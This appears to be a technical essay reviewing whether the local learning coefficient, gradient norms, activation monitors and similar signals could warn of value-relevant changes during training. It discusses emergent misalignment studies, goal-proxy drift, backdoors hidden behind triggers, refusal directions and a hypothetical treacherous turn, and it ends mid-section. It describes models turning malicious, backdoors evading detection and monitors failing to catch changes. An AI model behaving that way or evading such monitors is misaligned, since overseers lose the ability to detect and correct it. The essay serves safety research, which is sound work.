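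*The Ignition Index* (2026) is closer to an automatic alarm, because it used a standard algorithm to look for abrupt changes in an index inspired by global workspace theory, an account of consciousness. It measured the index at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the algorithm found a change at step 256, where the average index rose by 67 percent. It found none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the index stayed close to zero for much of that model's training, so the result may mean only that the index is insensitive at that size. The algorithm also required every stage to contain at least three checkpoints. Since most of the checkpoints were at doubling intervals, a late stage would have had to last for most of the run.

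Research on learned concepts suggests that development can be spread across the whole network. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) used eight checkpoints of several models, including three Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. In the Pythia models, the extracted concepts' effect on predictions tended to grow during training at every layer sampled. According to the study, eight checkpoints can't show whether the change was smooth between them.

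Behavior may be the most consistent signal across sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined the probabilities that models assign to words, at 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model, and argues that models of different sizes go through the same phases. If that is right, a developer could learn the usual sequence of phases from a small model and look for departures from it in a large one. But this would only cover phases that already show in the model's outputs.

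The clearest stage detected in a large model is still the formation of induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, which was visible in the ordinary loss curve alone.

### Do many small transitions average out?

One explanation for the smooth LLC curves of the larger Pythia models is averaging. A large model learns many things, and even if it learns each one suddenly, the sum of many small jumps at different times looks like a steady rise.

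Suppose the LLC rises by 300 over a run, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 4, about the same as in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model. The error in the difference between neighboring estimates then has a standard deviation of about 5.7. If the rise consists of 10 equal jumps, each adds 30 and stands out clearly, but if it consists of 100, each adds only 3 and can't be distinguished from noise.

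Some of the evidence fits. The LLC curves were irregular only in the Pythia models with 14 to 70 million parameters, and the ignition index changed abruptly only in the smaller of its two models. But both results have other explanations. Urdshals and colleagues suspected that an unstable training run had caused a very large LLC estimate late in the smallest model, so some of the irregularity may be unrelated to learning. Their curves also start at step 2,000, after many early transitions would have finished. And if the sampler damages the model badly enough, the LLC curve partly follows the loss curve, which is smooth.

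If averaging alone hid the separate jumps, they should reappear when smaller parts of the network are measured. The study of Pythia-1B partly tested this explanation, and the results mostly count against it. The Fisher traces of the 144 components rose and fell together, with a median correlation of 0.91 between pairs of components, compared with 0.47 for their causal effects. A shared trend seems to have shaped these curves, rather than a sum of unrelated jumps. The test is not decisive, because a single MLP in this model has over 33 million parameters and could contain many transitions of its own, and because the measurements used only bracket strings.

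Averaging also doesn't hide every jump. Large ones remain visible, as with the induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. The argument therefore applies best to small, specialized reorganizations, and unfortunately a value-relevant change could well be one of these.

A smooth whole-model curve is thus poor evidence that nothing has reorganized. Refined measurements include fewer other changes that could hide the one of interest, but in Pythia-1B neither the Fisher trace nor the count of constrained directions would have been enough to detect the reorganization, even when measured on single components.

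### The distance to the frontier

The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but an older open model gives a rough lower bound. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, more than two years before today's strongest models. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The largest Pythia model with LLC estimates has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Llama 3.1 took about 3,000 times as much compute to train as that Pythia model, and about 20,000 times as much as Pythia-1B.

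Pythia models were also trained only to predict text, whereas current models then go through extensive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Urdshals and colleagues say that their framework does not yet explain the capabilities gained in these later phases. Their theory assumes that data points are independent, which is a reasonable approximation for separate passages of pretraining text but a much poorer one for reinforcement learning.

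Many recent models also send each token through only some of their parts, called experts. A small change in the parameters can then switch a token from one expert to another and make the loss jump. The theory behind the LLC assumes a loss without such jumps. Experiments on the Pythia models cannot measure how much this matters in practice, because those models have no experts.

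## Sudden misalignment during fine-tuning as a test

Most of the reorganizations in earlier experiments involved skills such as copying, sorting or closing brackets, but emergent misalignment involves values. The term refers to broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the team had selected and 6 percent of the time on 48 preregistered questions, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

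Sudden misalignment during fine-tuning is well suited to testing an alarm. Researchers know what harmful change to expect, and it counts as value-relevant because it appears in situations the fine-tuning data did not cover. A run takes tens or hundreds of steps, so they can save and examine checkpoints throughout. They can also train the same model on harmless answers to the same questions, providing the comparison runs that most studies of small models lacked.

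Insecure code is not the best choice of data for this test, because it consistently misaligns only some models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on it, with two random seeds each, and found consistent misalignment in only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Reckless medical advice lowered alignment scores in all 12 models they trained on it. This was partly to be expected, since many of the test questions also concerned people's safety.

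### Gradient norm and adapter rotation

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an alarm this way. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, on 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky answer and a safe one. The risky answers came from an existing dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the safe ones. Some runs used risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others used the opposite order. Each phase lasted about 700 steps.

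Training changed only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of new parameters attached to a frozen model. An adapter changes a weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. One version of the experiment used a single adapter of rank 1, in which $B$ and $A$ are each just a list of numbers. The other used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

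To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, at some of the checkpoints. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

They compared this behavior with two signals from training. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, so it measures how steeply the loss slopes at the current parameters. It costs almost nothing, because training computes the gradient anyway. Adapter rotation measures whether the adapter's weights change direction as they move. If $v_t$ is the list of weights at step $t$, the rotation score is

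$$c_t = \frac{(v_{t-5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t+5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert}.$$

This is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and 1 if they double back.

The rotation score has two weaknesses as an alarm. It needs the weights from five steps later, so it is always at least five steps late. It also reacts to noise. In a random walk with many dimensions, each stretch of the path is nearly perpendicular to the one before, which gives a score close to 0. So when learning slows and noise makes up more of the movement, the score rises from −1 toward 0 even if the underlying direction stays the same. Rao and colleagues left out very small movements, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

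Neither signal consistently tracked misaligned behavior. According to Rao and colleagues, an earlier study by Turner and colleagues identified a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, but Rao's team could not reproduce a signal that predicted one. The gradient norm in their experiment spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, when the data switched between risky and safe. It also spiked near step 200, which they regard as spurious. An alarm based on the gradient norm would have detected the change of dataset, which the developer already knew about.

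Gradients were also smaller during the safe phase. The researchers suggest the model may have been resisting misalignment. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o's safe answers resembled what the model would have written anyway, so it had less to learn.

With the rank-1 adapter, the rotation score spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase, but not in the later phases. It also rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, with larger swings later on, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

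These negative results are useful but not decisive. The comparison appears to be visual, and it pairs the rotation spike from the rank-1 run with behavior that the paper labels as coming from the rank-32 run. The evidence also comes from one model and mainly one dataset. Since neither signal measures degeneracy, their failure doesn't show that the LLC would fail too.

### The effect of answer length

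In the same experiment, the model recovered from misalignment almost instantly, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. The safe answers had originally been much longer. With those longer answers, five training steps on 40 safe examples sharply reduced the share of misaligned answers, and another phase of training on risky data did not misalign the model again. After the lengths were matched, risky data could misalign the model a second time.

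Fast recovery may still be real in other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, and training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5 percent. Still, given Rao and colleagues' experience, anyone who sees a sudden change during fine-tuning has to rule out differences in the form of the data before concluding that the model's values changed.

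### Early signs in behavior and loss

Some kinds of bad behavior appear before others. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and math data in *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The data for each subject came in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. A judge model scored checkpoints from every two steps for hallucination (making up facts) and malice. With misaligned medical data, hallucination rose from step 2, and malice started to rise at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, malice had reached 31 out of 100 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. Runs on the normal data stayed near zero.

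Park and colleagues report a lead time of 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps. The onsets they report imply only 6 or 7 checkpoints, so the longer figure presumably depends on a different definition of when each behavior emerges.

Hallucination was also not a specific warning of malice. In the math runs it rose above 60 while malice stayed near zero, so an alarm based on it would have fired in both subjects and correctly predicted malice in only one. Hallucination is also close to what the bad medical data teach, since a model that learns to give false answers will make up facts. Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar with insecure code, where truthfulness declined in 13 combinations of model and seed and general alignment in only 7. Truthfulness was also more closely tied than general alignment was to how well the model had learned the task.

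Training loss also has some predictive value. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on several narrow datasets. In most cases, the lower a model's loss on the harmful data, the more misaligned it was on unrelated questions. They then varied the learning-rate schedule on one dataset, looking for runs that learned the data just as well but stayed better aligned. When they tested with at least 200 questions, the largest alignment advantage they found was about 4 points out of 100.

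The loss thus indicates how thoroughly a model has learned harmful data, but a low loss doesn't show whether the data was harmful. Zhang and colleagues also found that the original model's activations on test questions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later alignment scores between questions. These activations could help a developer choose questions that are likely to expose a problem, but they can't indicate when the problem will start because they are recorded before fine-tuning.

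### Activations at low doses of bad data

Activations can reveal bad training data that behavioral tests miss. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it misaligned the original model, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. When the researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became clearly more active at 5 percent bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned behavior appeared at between 25 and 75 percent bad data, depending on the subject.

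An exploratory post, *emergent misalignment evident in activations*, describes a similar gap in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It compares models fine-tuned on various shares of bad medical advice with a clean model fine-tuned only on good advice. Training on 5 percent bad advice moved the activations 28 percent as far from the clean model's as training on 100 percent did, and training on 10 percent moved them 45 percent as far. Judge models flagged few answers until the share reached 50 percent, even with questions optimized to expose misalignment. But two models trained on different samples of good advice would also differ somewhat, so part of the 28 percent may have nothing to do with misalignment.

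These experiments also compared finished models, whereas an alarm has to detect a change between checkpoints of a single run. Sensitivity to a low dose therefore doesn't show how early an alarm would go off. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested detection during training in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose seven directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 steps, they measured how far the average activations on 115 neutral prompts had shifted along each direction. They then used a statistical model, fitted to other fine-tuning runs, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts.

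The table shows results for 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to fit the statistical model. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts along the seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Overall size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
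| Overall size of the adapter's weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The seven-direction monitor was accurate but rarely early. Across 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the misalignment rate crossed 6 percent in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its accuracy also depended on the setting: it missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints when full fine-tuning replaced adapters, and all of them on an unfamiliar 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, until the team recalibrated it.

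Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned each of the four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same prompts. In two of the models, training on the harmless answers shifted the activations 65 and 72 percent as far as training on the dangerous ones did, yet fewer than 1 percent of the answers the models gave after the harmless training were misaligned. A signal that measures only how much a model has changed would be poor at distinguishing such harmless runs from dangerous ones, and the LLC could have the same problem.

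### A jump in the model or in the scoring

A gradual change in the model can produce a sudden rise in misaligned answers. Suppose the alignment scores at each checkpoint follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily from 80 to 20 over 60 steps. Answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, as in Rao and colleagues' experiment.

| Step | Average score | Share of answers below 30 |
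|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Almost 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 40 | 16% |
| 50 | 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 20 | 84% |

Halfway through the decline, the judge has flagged almost nothing. A plot of the flagged share would make it look as if the model was stable for 30 steps and then rapidly turned bad.

The same effect could explain much of why activations appear to change before behavior does. Suppose the activations moved exactly in step with the average score. When they had moved 28 percent of the way, the average would be about 63, and only about one answer in 2,000 would score below 30. The activations would seem to give an early warning, but the average score would have shown the change just as early.

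Rao and colleagues discuss this problem, noting that alignment has no smooth, calibrated measure, though their own scoring rule also relies on cutoffs. Cutoffs can't account for all of the sharpness, because other studies found fast changes in average scores. Schreiber and Goldstein compared two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, one trained on insecure code and one on secure code. The difference in average scores stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. In Park and colleagues' medical runs, malice scores reached 31 or 47 within about three checkpoints of onset.

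Schreiber and Goldstein report that models had learned 93 percent of the insecure-code task, on average, before misalignment appeared. They dated the onset by the last checkpoint where the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant. A larger test would detect smaller differences, so it might place the onset earlier.

Researchers could learn more from the full distribution of scores. If answers get gradually worse, a cutoff exaggerates the jump. If nearly every answer is either clearly good or clearly harmful, the average and the flagged share move together, and the jump in behavior is real. But even a real jump can have a gradual cause. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer rise steadily from −6 to 6 during a run. The probability stays below 5 percent for the first quarter of the run, then climbs to 95 percent over the next half. Users would see the model's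 behavior change quickly even though the underlying change was steady.

Some evidence points to a gradual cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* studied the same Qwen model as Rao and colleagues and found that four unrelated harmful datasets relied on a shared set of persona directions, which the model had before fine-tuning. The first gradient step was already measurably connected to broad misalignment. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens an existing persona, the change may be more an adjustment than a reorganization, and it may be too small to alter the LLC.

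### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody appears to have published measurements of the LLC or the Hessian through a run that produces emergent misalignment. The nearest equivalent is Rao and colleagues' gradient norm, which measures slope. Zhang and colleagues list sharpness, a measure of curvature, among their plans for future work.

New methods have reduced the compute needed to track curvature in large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces critical sharpness, which takes fewer than 10 forward passes (runs of the model without calculating gradients), and applies it to models with 7 billion parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness by perturbing the weights. In Pythia-14M, this estimate closely followed the Hessian's largest eigenvalue throughout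 pretraining. Both papers also examine fine-tuning, but they focus on what a model forgets, not on emergent misalignment.

Rao and colleagues' model and financial data would be a good starting point, because they produce misalignment in a model small enough for repeated LLC estimates. The experiment would need several kinds of run, each with several seeds:

| Fine-tuning run | Expected misalignment | Explanation it helps rule out |
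|---|---|---|
| Risky advice | Yes | – |
| Safe advice with matched answer lengths | No | The signal responds to any fine-tuning |
| Harmless data that shift the activations equally far | No | The signal responds to the size of the change |
| Risky advice, with the persona directions removed from the activations | No | The signal responds to learning the risky answers |

The run with the persona directions removed is the most informative, because the model trains on the same data as in the risky run. Removing the directions could itself disturb the landscape, but the persona study also provides a check on this. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients instead of the activations left the misalignment rate at 26.6 percent. A signal of misalignment should therefore appear in that run and be absent when the directions are removed from the activations.

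Full fine-tuning might provide another comparison. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that low-rank adapters brought out the misaligned persona in Qwen2.5 models, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. This cannot be a general rule, because Nghiem and colleagues obtained dangerous checkpoints by fully fine-tuning other models.

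The experimenters would also have to decide which loss to use. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the loss of alignment depends on how much the model's predictions change on data that represent the desired behavior, which may differ greatly from the fine-tuning data. So it would make sense to estimate the LLC twice, once on the financial data and once on ordinary questions with well-behaved answers. A variant of critical sharpness serves this purpose by measuring how one loss curves along the direction in which training on another loss moves the parameters. Fine-tuning checkpoints are usually not at a minimum of either loss, so a third estimate could follow the Pythia-1B study and measure departures from the checkpoint's own predictions.

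Sampling only the adapter's parameters would be a mistake, because the adapter's LLC would probably rise early in every run, whether or not the run was harmful. Adapters usually start with $B$ at zero, when $A$ can take any value without affecting the model's output, and this freedom disappears as $B$ grows. The experimenters could instead sample the model's full weights or the weights of particular attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked heads by their connection to misalignment and found that three of the top five recurred in every fine-tuned model it examined. Those three heads are obvious places to estimate a refined LLC.

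To measure behavior, the experimenters should ask the model at least 200 questions at each checkpoint and keep every score, so that they can compare averages with cutoffs. They could also track the log-odds of fixed harmful answers against harmless ones of equal length, which doesn't require a judge. They should use some of the harmless runs to set the rule for when the alarm fires, then test the rule on runs they haven't looked at.

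The measurements would take a large but manageable amount of compute. If we scale up from the largest Pythia model that Urdshals and colleagues measured, each LLC estimate should take about 7 hours on an H200. With three seeds for each of the four kinds of run, and 30 checkpoints per run, estimating one version of the LLC would take about 2,500 hours. Measuring curvature and activations would add little to that.

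The LLC would pass if it changed before the average alignment score fell in most of the risky runs, changed again when a later phase misaligned a recovered model, and stayed steady in the harmless runs. If it changed just as much with the persona directions removed from the activations, it would be tracking how well the model had learned the financial answers. If it did not change in any of the runs, it would have missed a value-relevant change detectable with eight questions. Even if the LLC passed, researchers would have to compare it with Nghiem and colleagues' monitor at the same false-alarm rate, because that monitor needs only 115 prompts per checkpoint.

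## Value changes that leave the loss landscape unchanged

A model's goal can change while the loss landscape around its parameters stays exactly the same. This can happen when the intended goal and something else always occur together in the training data, because pursuing either one then fits the data equally well.

### A goal and a proxy

Suppose a model gives each answer a score of $ax_1+bx_2$, and the correct score is $x_1$. The input $x_1$ measures what the developers want, such as whether the answer is true. The input $x_2$ measures a proxy, such as whether the answer sounds confident. In the training data the two are always equal, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average squared error is then

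$$(a+b-1)^2.$$

The model makes no errors anywhere on the line $a+b=1$. At $(1,0)$ it scores answers only by the goal, and at $(0,1)$ only by the proxy.

Adding some amount to $a$ and subtracting it from $b$ does not change the loss, so the landscape is the same around every point on the line. At each point, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 4 across the line and 0 along it, and the LLC is 1/2. Even a badly biased LLC estimator would have the same bias at every point. The Fisher information and the model's outputs on the training data don't change either, so several signals that take less compute than the LLC also fail to detect movement along the line.

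Gradient descent alone would not move the model along the line. Every training example changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its starting value, and the random initialization determines where on the line the model ends up. Something similar happened with real networks in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, where transformers trained on data that fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule learned different rules depending on the random seed and the training settings.

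A change during the run needs another force, such as weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which moves a model at $(1,0)$ toward $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where the model weights the proxy and the goal equally. If weight decay removes 0.01 percent of each weight per step, the difference between $a$ and $b$ halves about every 6,900 steps, while the prediction error stays close to zero.

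### Data that separate the two

If the developers collect new data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, the loss becomes

$$(a-1)^2+b^2.$$

This is 0 for the pure goal, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 for the pure proxy. An ordinary test on the right data therefore exposes the change, and measuring the geometry adds little information. With the sampler settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, the LLC estimate on the new data would be about 0.3 at $(1,0)$ and −22 at $(0,1)$. The negative value only means that the sampler moved toward the goal, where the loss is lower, which the developers could have learned from the loss without sampling.

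If they have such data but don't know the correct scores, they could compare the outputs of two checkpoints. The scores at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ differ by $x_1-x_2$, so their average squared difference is 2. The method from the Pythia-1B study also needs no correct answers, because it measures departures from the checkpoint's own predictions, but here it would give an LLC of 1 at every point on the line. The whole model's susceptibility to the new data is also the same at both ends, because the terms that differ cancel over the sampler's symmetric movements.

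Removing a component works better. Setting $b$ to zero leaves the training loss unchanged at $(1,0)$ and raises it by 1 at $(0,1)$, so this test detects the change even on the original data. But the developers would have to know which weight responds to the proxy.

The developers could use the geometry to find the right test data. The zero eigenvalue shows that the training data leave one direction free. The developers could move the model in that direction and search for the inputs whose scores change most, which would be those where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. This is harder in a large network, which has a vast number of free directions, most of them harmless.

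In real training data, a goal and its proxy are rarely perfectly correlated. If one example in a thousand came from the independent data, the pure proxy would have a loss of 0.002 on the whole mixture, and training would slowly push the model back toward the goal. The difference would be easy to miss in the average loss but obvious if those examples were tested separately.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote Watanabe's warning that a parameter in a singular model has no unique role, so inspecting the parameters cannot show whether the model has learned what its designer intended.

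### Behavior behind a trigger

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. An attacker can create one by adding examples with the trigger to the training data. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) explains that this poisoning preserves performance on clean test data, which makes it hard for the victim to notice.

The effect on the estimated LLC depends on how often the trigger appears in the data used for the estimate. Let $c$ be the strength of the triggered behavior and $p$ the share of examples with the trigger, and suppose the loss on those examples is lowest at $c = 1$. They add $p(c-1)^2$ to the overall loss. In theory, this term contributes 1/2 to the LLC however rare the trigger is. With one example in 100,000 and the language-model settings, it contributes only about 0.000002 to the estimate, because the pull toward the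 checkpoint is much stronger than the term's slight curvature.

A much larger $n\beta$ of 72,400 and a weak pull would raise the contribution to about 0.3 if the sampler's data included enough examples with the trigger. Urdshals and colleagues used about 12,800 passages for each estimate on their largest Pythia model. If one passage in 100,000 contained the trigger, there would be an 88 percent chance that none of the 12,800 did. Without the trigger, $c$ has no effect on the loss, and the LLC estimate is the same whether the behavior is strong or missing.

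The plain loss can reveal a backdoor if developers look at the right examples. *Backdoor Learning Curves* tracks the loss on examples with the trigger, which falls as the model learns the backdoor. BaDLoss, the method in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), doesn't require knowing the trigger. It trains a model for a few epochs and records the loss of every training example at each epoch. It then compares these histories with those of a small set of examples known to be clean. Backdoor examples stand out because the model has to learn features that ordinary data lack. The defender removes them and retrains the model.

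BaDLoss works because it keeps the losses of individual examples separate, whereas the LLC pools them. But BaDLoss can find a backdoor only if the training data contain the examples that teach it. A model might make a treacherous turn, behaving well until it recognizes that nobody is overseeing it. The trigger would be a feature of deployment, so there would be no poisoned examples to find. In AXRP's podcast interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland says he hopes a better-developed theory will someday make it possible to detect a planned treacherous turn.

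### Changes in a few directions

Some behavior that matters for safety depends on very little of a model's internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that, in each chat model it studied, one direction in the activations controls whether the model refuses a request. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but removing the direction from their activations effectively disabled refusal. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

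*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects this picture. It calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ. The directions for safety refusals are more like one another than like those for refusals of unclear requests. Removing directions also showed that refusal has several components. Yet steering a model along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. Refusal therefore seems to involve a few directions with a shared core, of the thousands available in a large model.

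A reversal along such a direction need not affect the LLC. Suppose a parameter $\theta$ determines whether the model refuses, and new training data move its best value from 1 to −1. The relevant part of the loss changes from $(\theta-1)^2$ to $(\theta+1)^2$. The behavior reverses, but the LLC contribution is 1/2 before and after, because the LLC depends on how tightly the data constrain a parameter, not on its value.

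Even if the change did constrain more parameters, noise in the estimates could hide it. With as much noise as in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, the change would have to constrain about 23 more parameters before the difference between two checkpoints' estimates exceeded twice its typical error. Estimates for a model with billions of parameters may well be noisier.

The refusal experiments altered the activations of finished models, so they don't show how refusal changes during training. But training may be able to change it easily. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research in which further training readily undid safety fine-tuning, and they infer that current methods create shallow structures. A developer who already knows the relevant direction can monitor it with an activation probe, which takes far less compute than estimating the LLC.

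### Slow drift

A value-relevant change can also be too gradual to produce a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as learning to use context, to affect degeneracy enough for plateaus to separate them. They expect qualitative changes in larger models to be more gradual, but still hope to find brief pauses between them.

Suppose a slow change in values raises the LLC by 20 over 100,000 steps, and a developer estimates it every 1,000 steps. The LLC rises by only 0.2 between estimates, far below the noise. Comparing the first and last estimates would reveal the total rise, but the LLC usually rises during training anyway, so the developer could not attribute the rise to a change in values.

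The weight-decay example is harder still, because the LLC stays the same throughout the run. A separate test on data that distinguish the goal from the proxy would detect the drift, possibly long before the proxy counted as much as the goal. With a loss of $(a-1)^2+b^2$, a model a tenth of the way along the line from goal to proxy would already have an error of 0.02 instead of 0.

### What the theory implies about new inputs

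These examples raise the question of whether singular learning theory can explain how a network behaves outside its training data. An early post by Hoogland, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, made an ambitious case for the theory, arguing that singularities in the set of lowest-loss parameters, such as points where two lines of solutions cross, determine how well a network generalizes. Hoogland also listed several doubts, the largest being whether Bayesian results apply to gradient descent.

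In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that the theory does not explain generalization. A network can usually express many functions that fit its training data, most of which would do badly on new inputs. A Bayesian learner's choice among them depends on its prior and on which function each parameter setting computes. Skalse objects that the theory abstracts away from both. It implies that learning favors settings with a low LLC, but not that these settings compute simple functions.

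Skalse illustrates this with a polynomial that has 15 parameters:

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\dots+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4.$$

The only training example requires $f(1)=1$. According to Skalse, a complicated solution such as $x^4$ has a lower LLC than a simpler one, because more parameter changes leave the function unchanged.

This example does not work as stated. Changing $\theta_1$ always changes $f(1)$ at the same rate, so every perfect solution has an LLC of 1/2. With training data at many values of $x$, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so the LLC is 5/2 whether the true function is $x$ or $x^4$. Only the multiplicity differs, and it slightly favors the simpler function.

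The argument holds for a different polynomial, $f(x)=u^3x^2+(1+v^3)x^4$, again with the single requirement that $f(1)=1$. The solution $x^4$, at $u=v=0$, has an LLC of 1/3, while the solution $x^2$, at $u=1$ and $v=-1$, has an LLC of 1/2. The more complicated function has the lower LLC and is therefore favored, as Skalse said could happen. The original example is just as much a problem for an alarm, because its solutions have the same LLC but behave differently everywhere except at $x=1$.

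In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet wrote that the theory comes close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalize at all, but not why neural networks actually do. Murfet conceded that some writing about the theory had let readers believe otherwise, and said it is currently useful for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse had already suggested that it might help there. The two therefore largely agree about its use for detecting reorganizations, but what a reorganization implies for new inputs remains unresolved.

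Murfet defended the LLC as a measure of a different kind of complexity. It measures how much information a learner needs to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a particular model, rather than the length of the shortest program for the function. He and Skalse both thought the polynomial was an unusual case and that a low LLC probably goes with simplicity in neural networks. Another commenter argued in support that if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit and many equivalent ways to use it, so simple data lead to a low LLC. Skalse answered that this assumes the world resembles a small network, which the theory cannot establish.

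*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* is more conciliatory. Skalse's own explanation is that far more parameter settings compute simple functions than complex ones. Foré pointed out that this is also a theory of singular models, and that researchers could study how it relates to the LLC.

Skalse also objected that the main theorems describe the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* similarly warns that the approximation errors could be exponentially large in high-dimensional networks with finite data. Murfet regards this as an empirical question. The free energy formula worked well with a few hundred examples in the toy model of superposition, but whether it works for large language models is still unknown.

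This debate was mostly about new data from the same source as the training data, since Skalse used "generalization" to mean low test error. Values matter most when the source changes, and the theory is less useful there. Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* observes that the usual assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution makes it hard to reason about cases such as a classifier trained on outdoor photographs of animals and used indoors.

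Yamazaki, Kawanabe, Watanabe and colleagues studied such shifts mathematically in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*. They derived an upper bound on the error of a Bayesian learner after a change in the data, and found that lower-order terms, which are negligible when the distribution stays the same, become important when it changes. The LLC is the coefficient of a leading term, so this is a reason for caution about relying on it alone.

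Goodfire's post derives a bound that holds for inputs from any source. Under this bound, a Bayesian learner's total error is at most the error of any good network it could represent, plus a chosen tolerance and the number of bits needed to specify that network. Another parameter setting counts as a close match to the good network only if it gives nearly the same output on every possible input, not just on average over the training data.

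The bound would not make the LLC an alarm for changing goals, because in the goal-and-proxy example the pure goal takes as many bits to specify as the pure proxy. The bound also limits a learner's total error while it keeps updating on correct answers, so it allows a burst of errors just after the data change. A deployed network with fixed parameters would not correct such errors by updating.

### When equal loss hides unequal complexity

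The best reply to the goal-and-proxy example is that it makes the two equally simple, which real goals and proxies seldom are. Suppose the proxy arrives as a ready-made input, $x_2$, while the model has to compute the goal from ten independent inputs, $z_1$ to $z_{10}$, each with variance 1. Its score is

$$a(\theta_1z_1+\dots+\theta_{10}z_{10})+bx_2.$$

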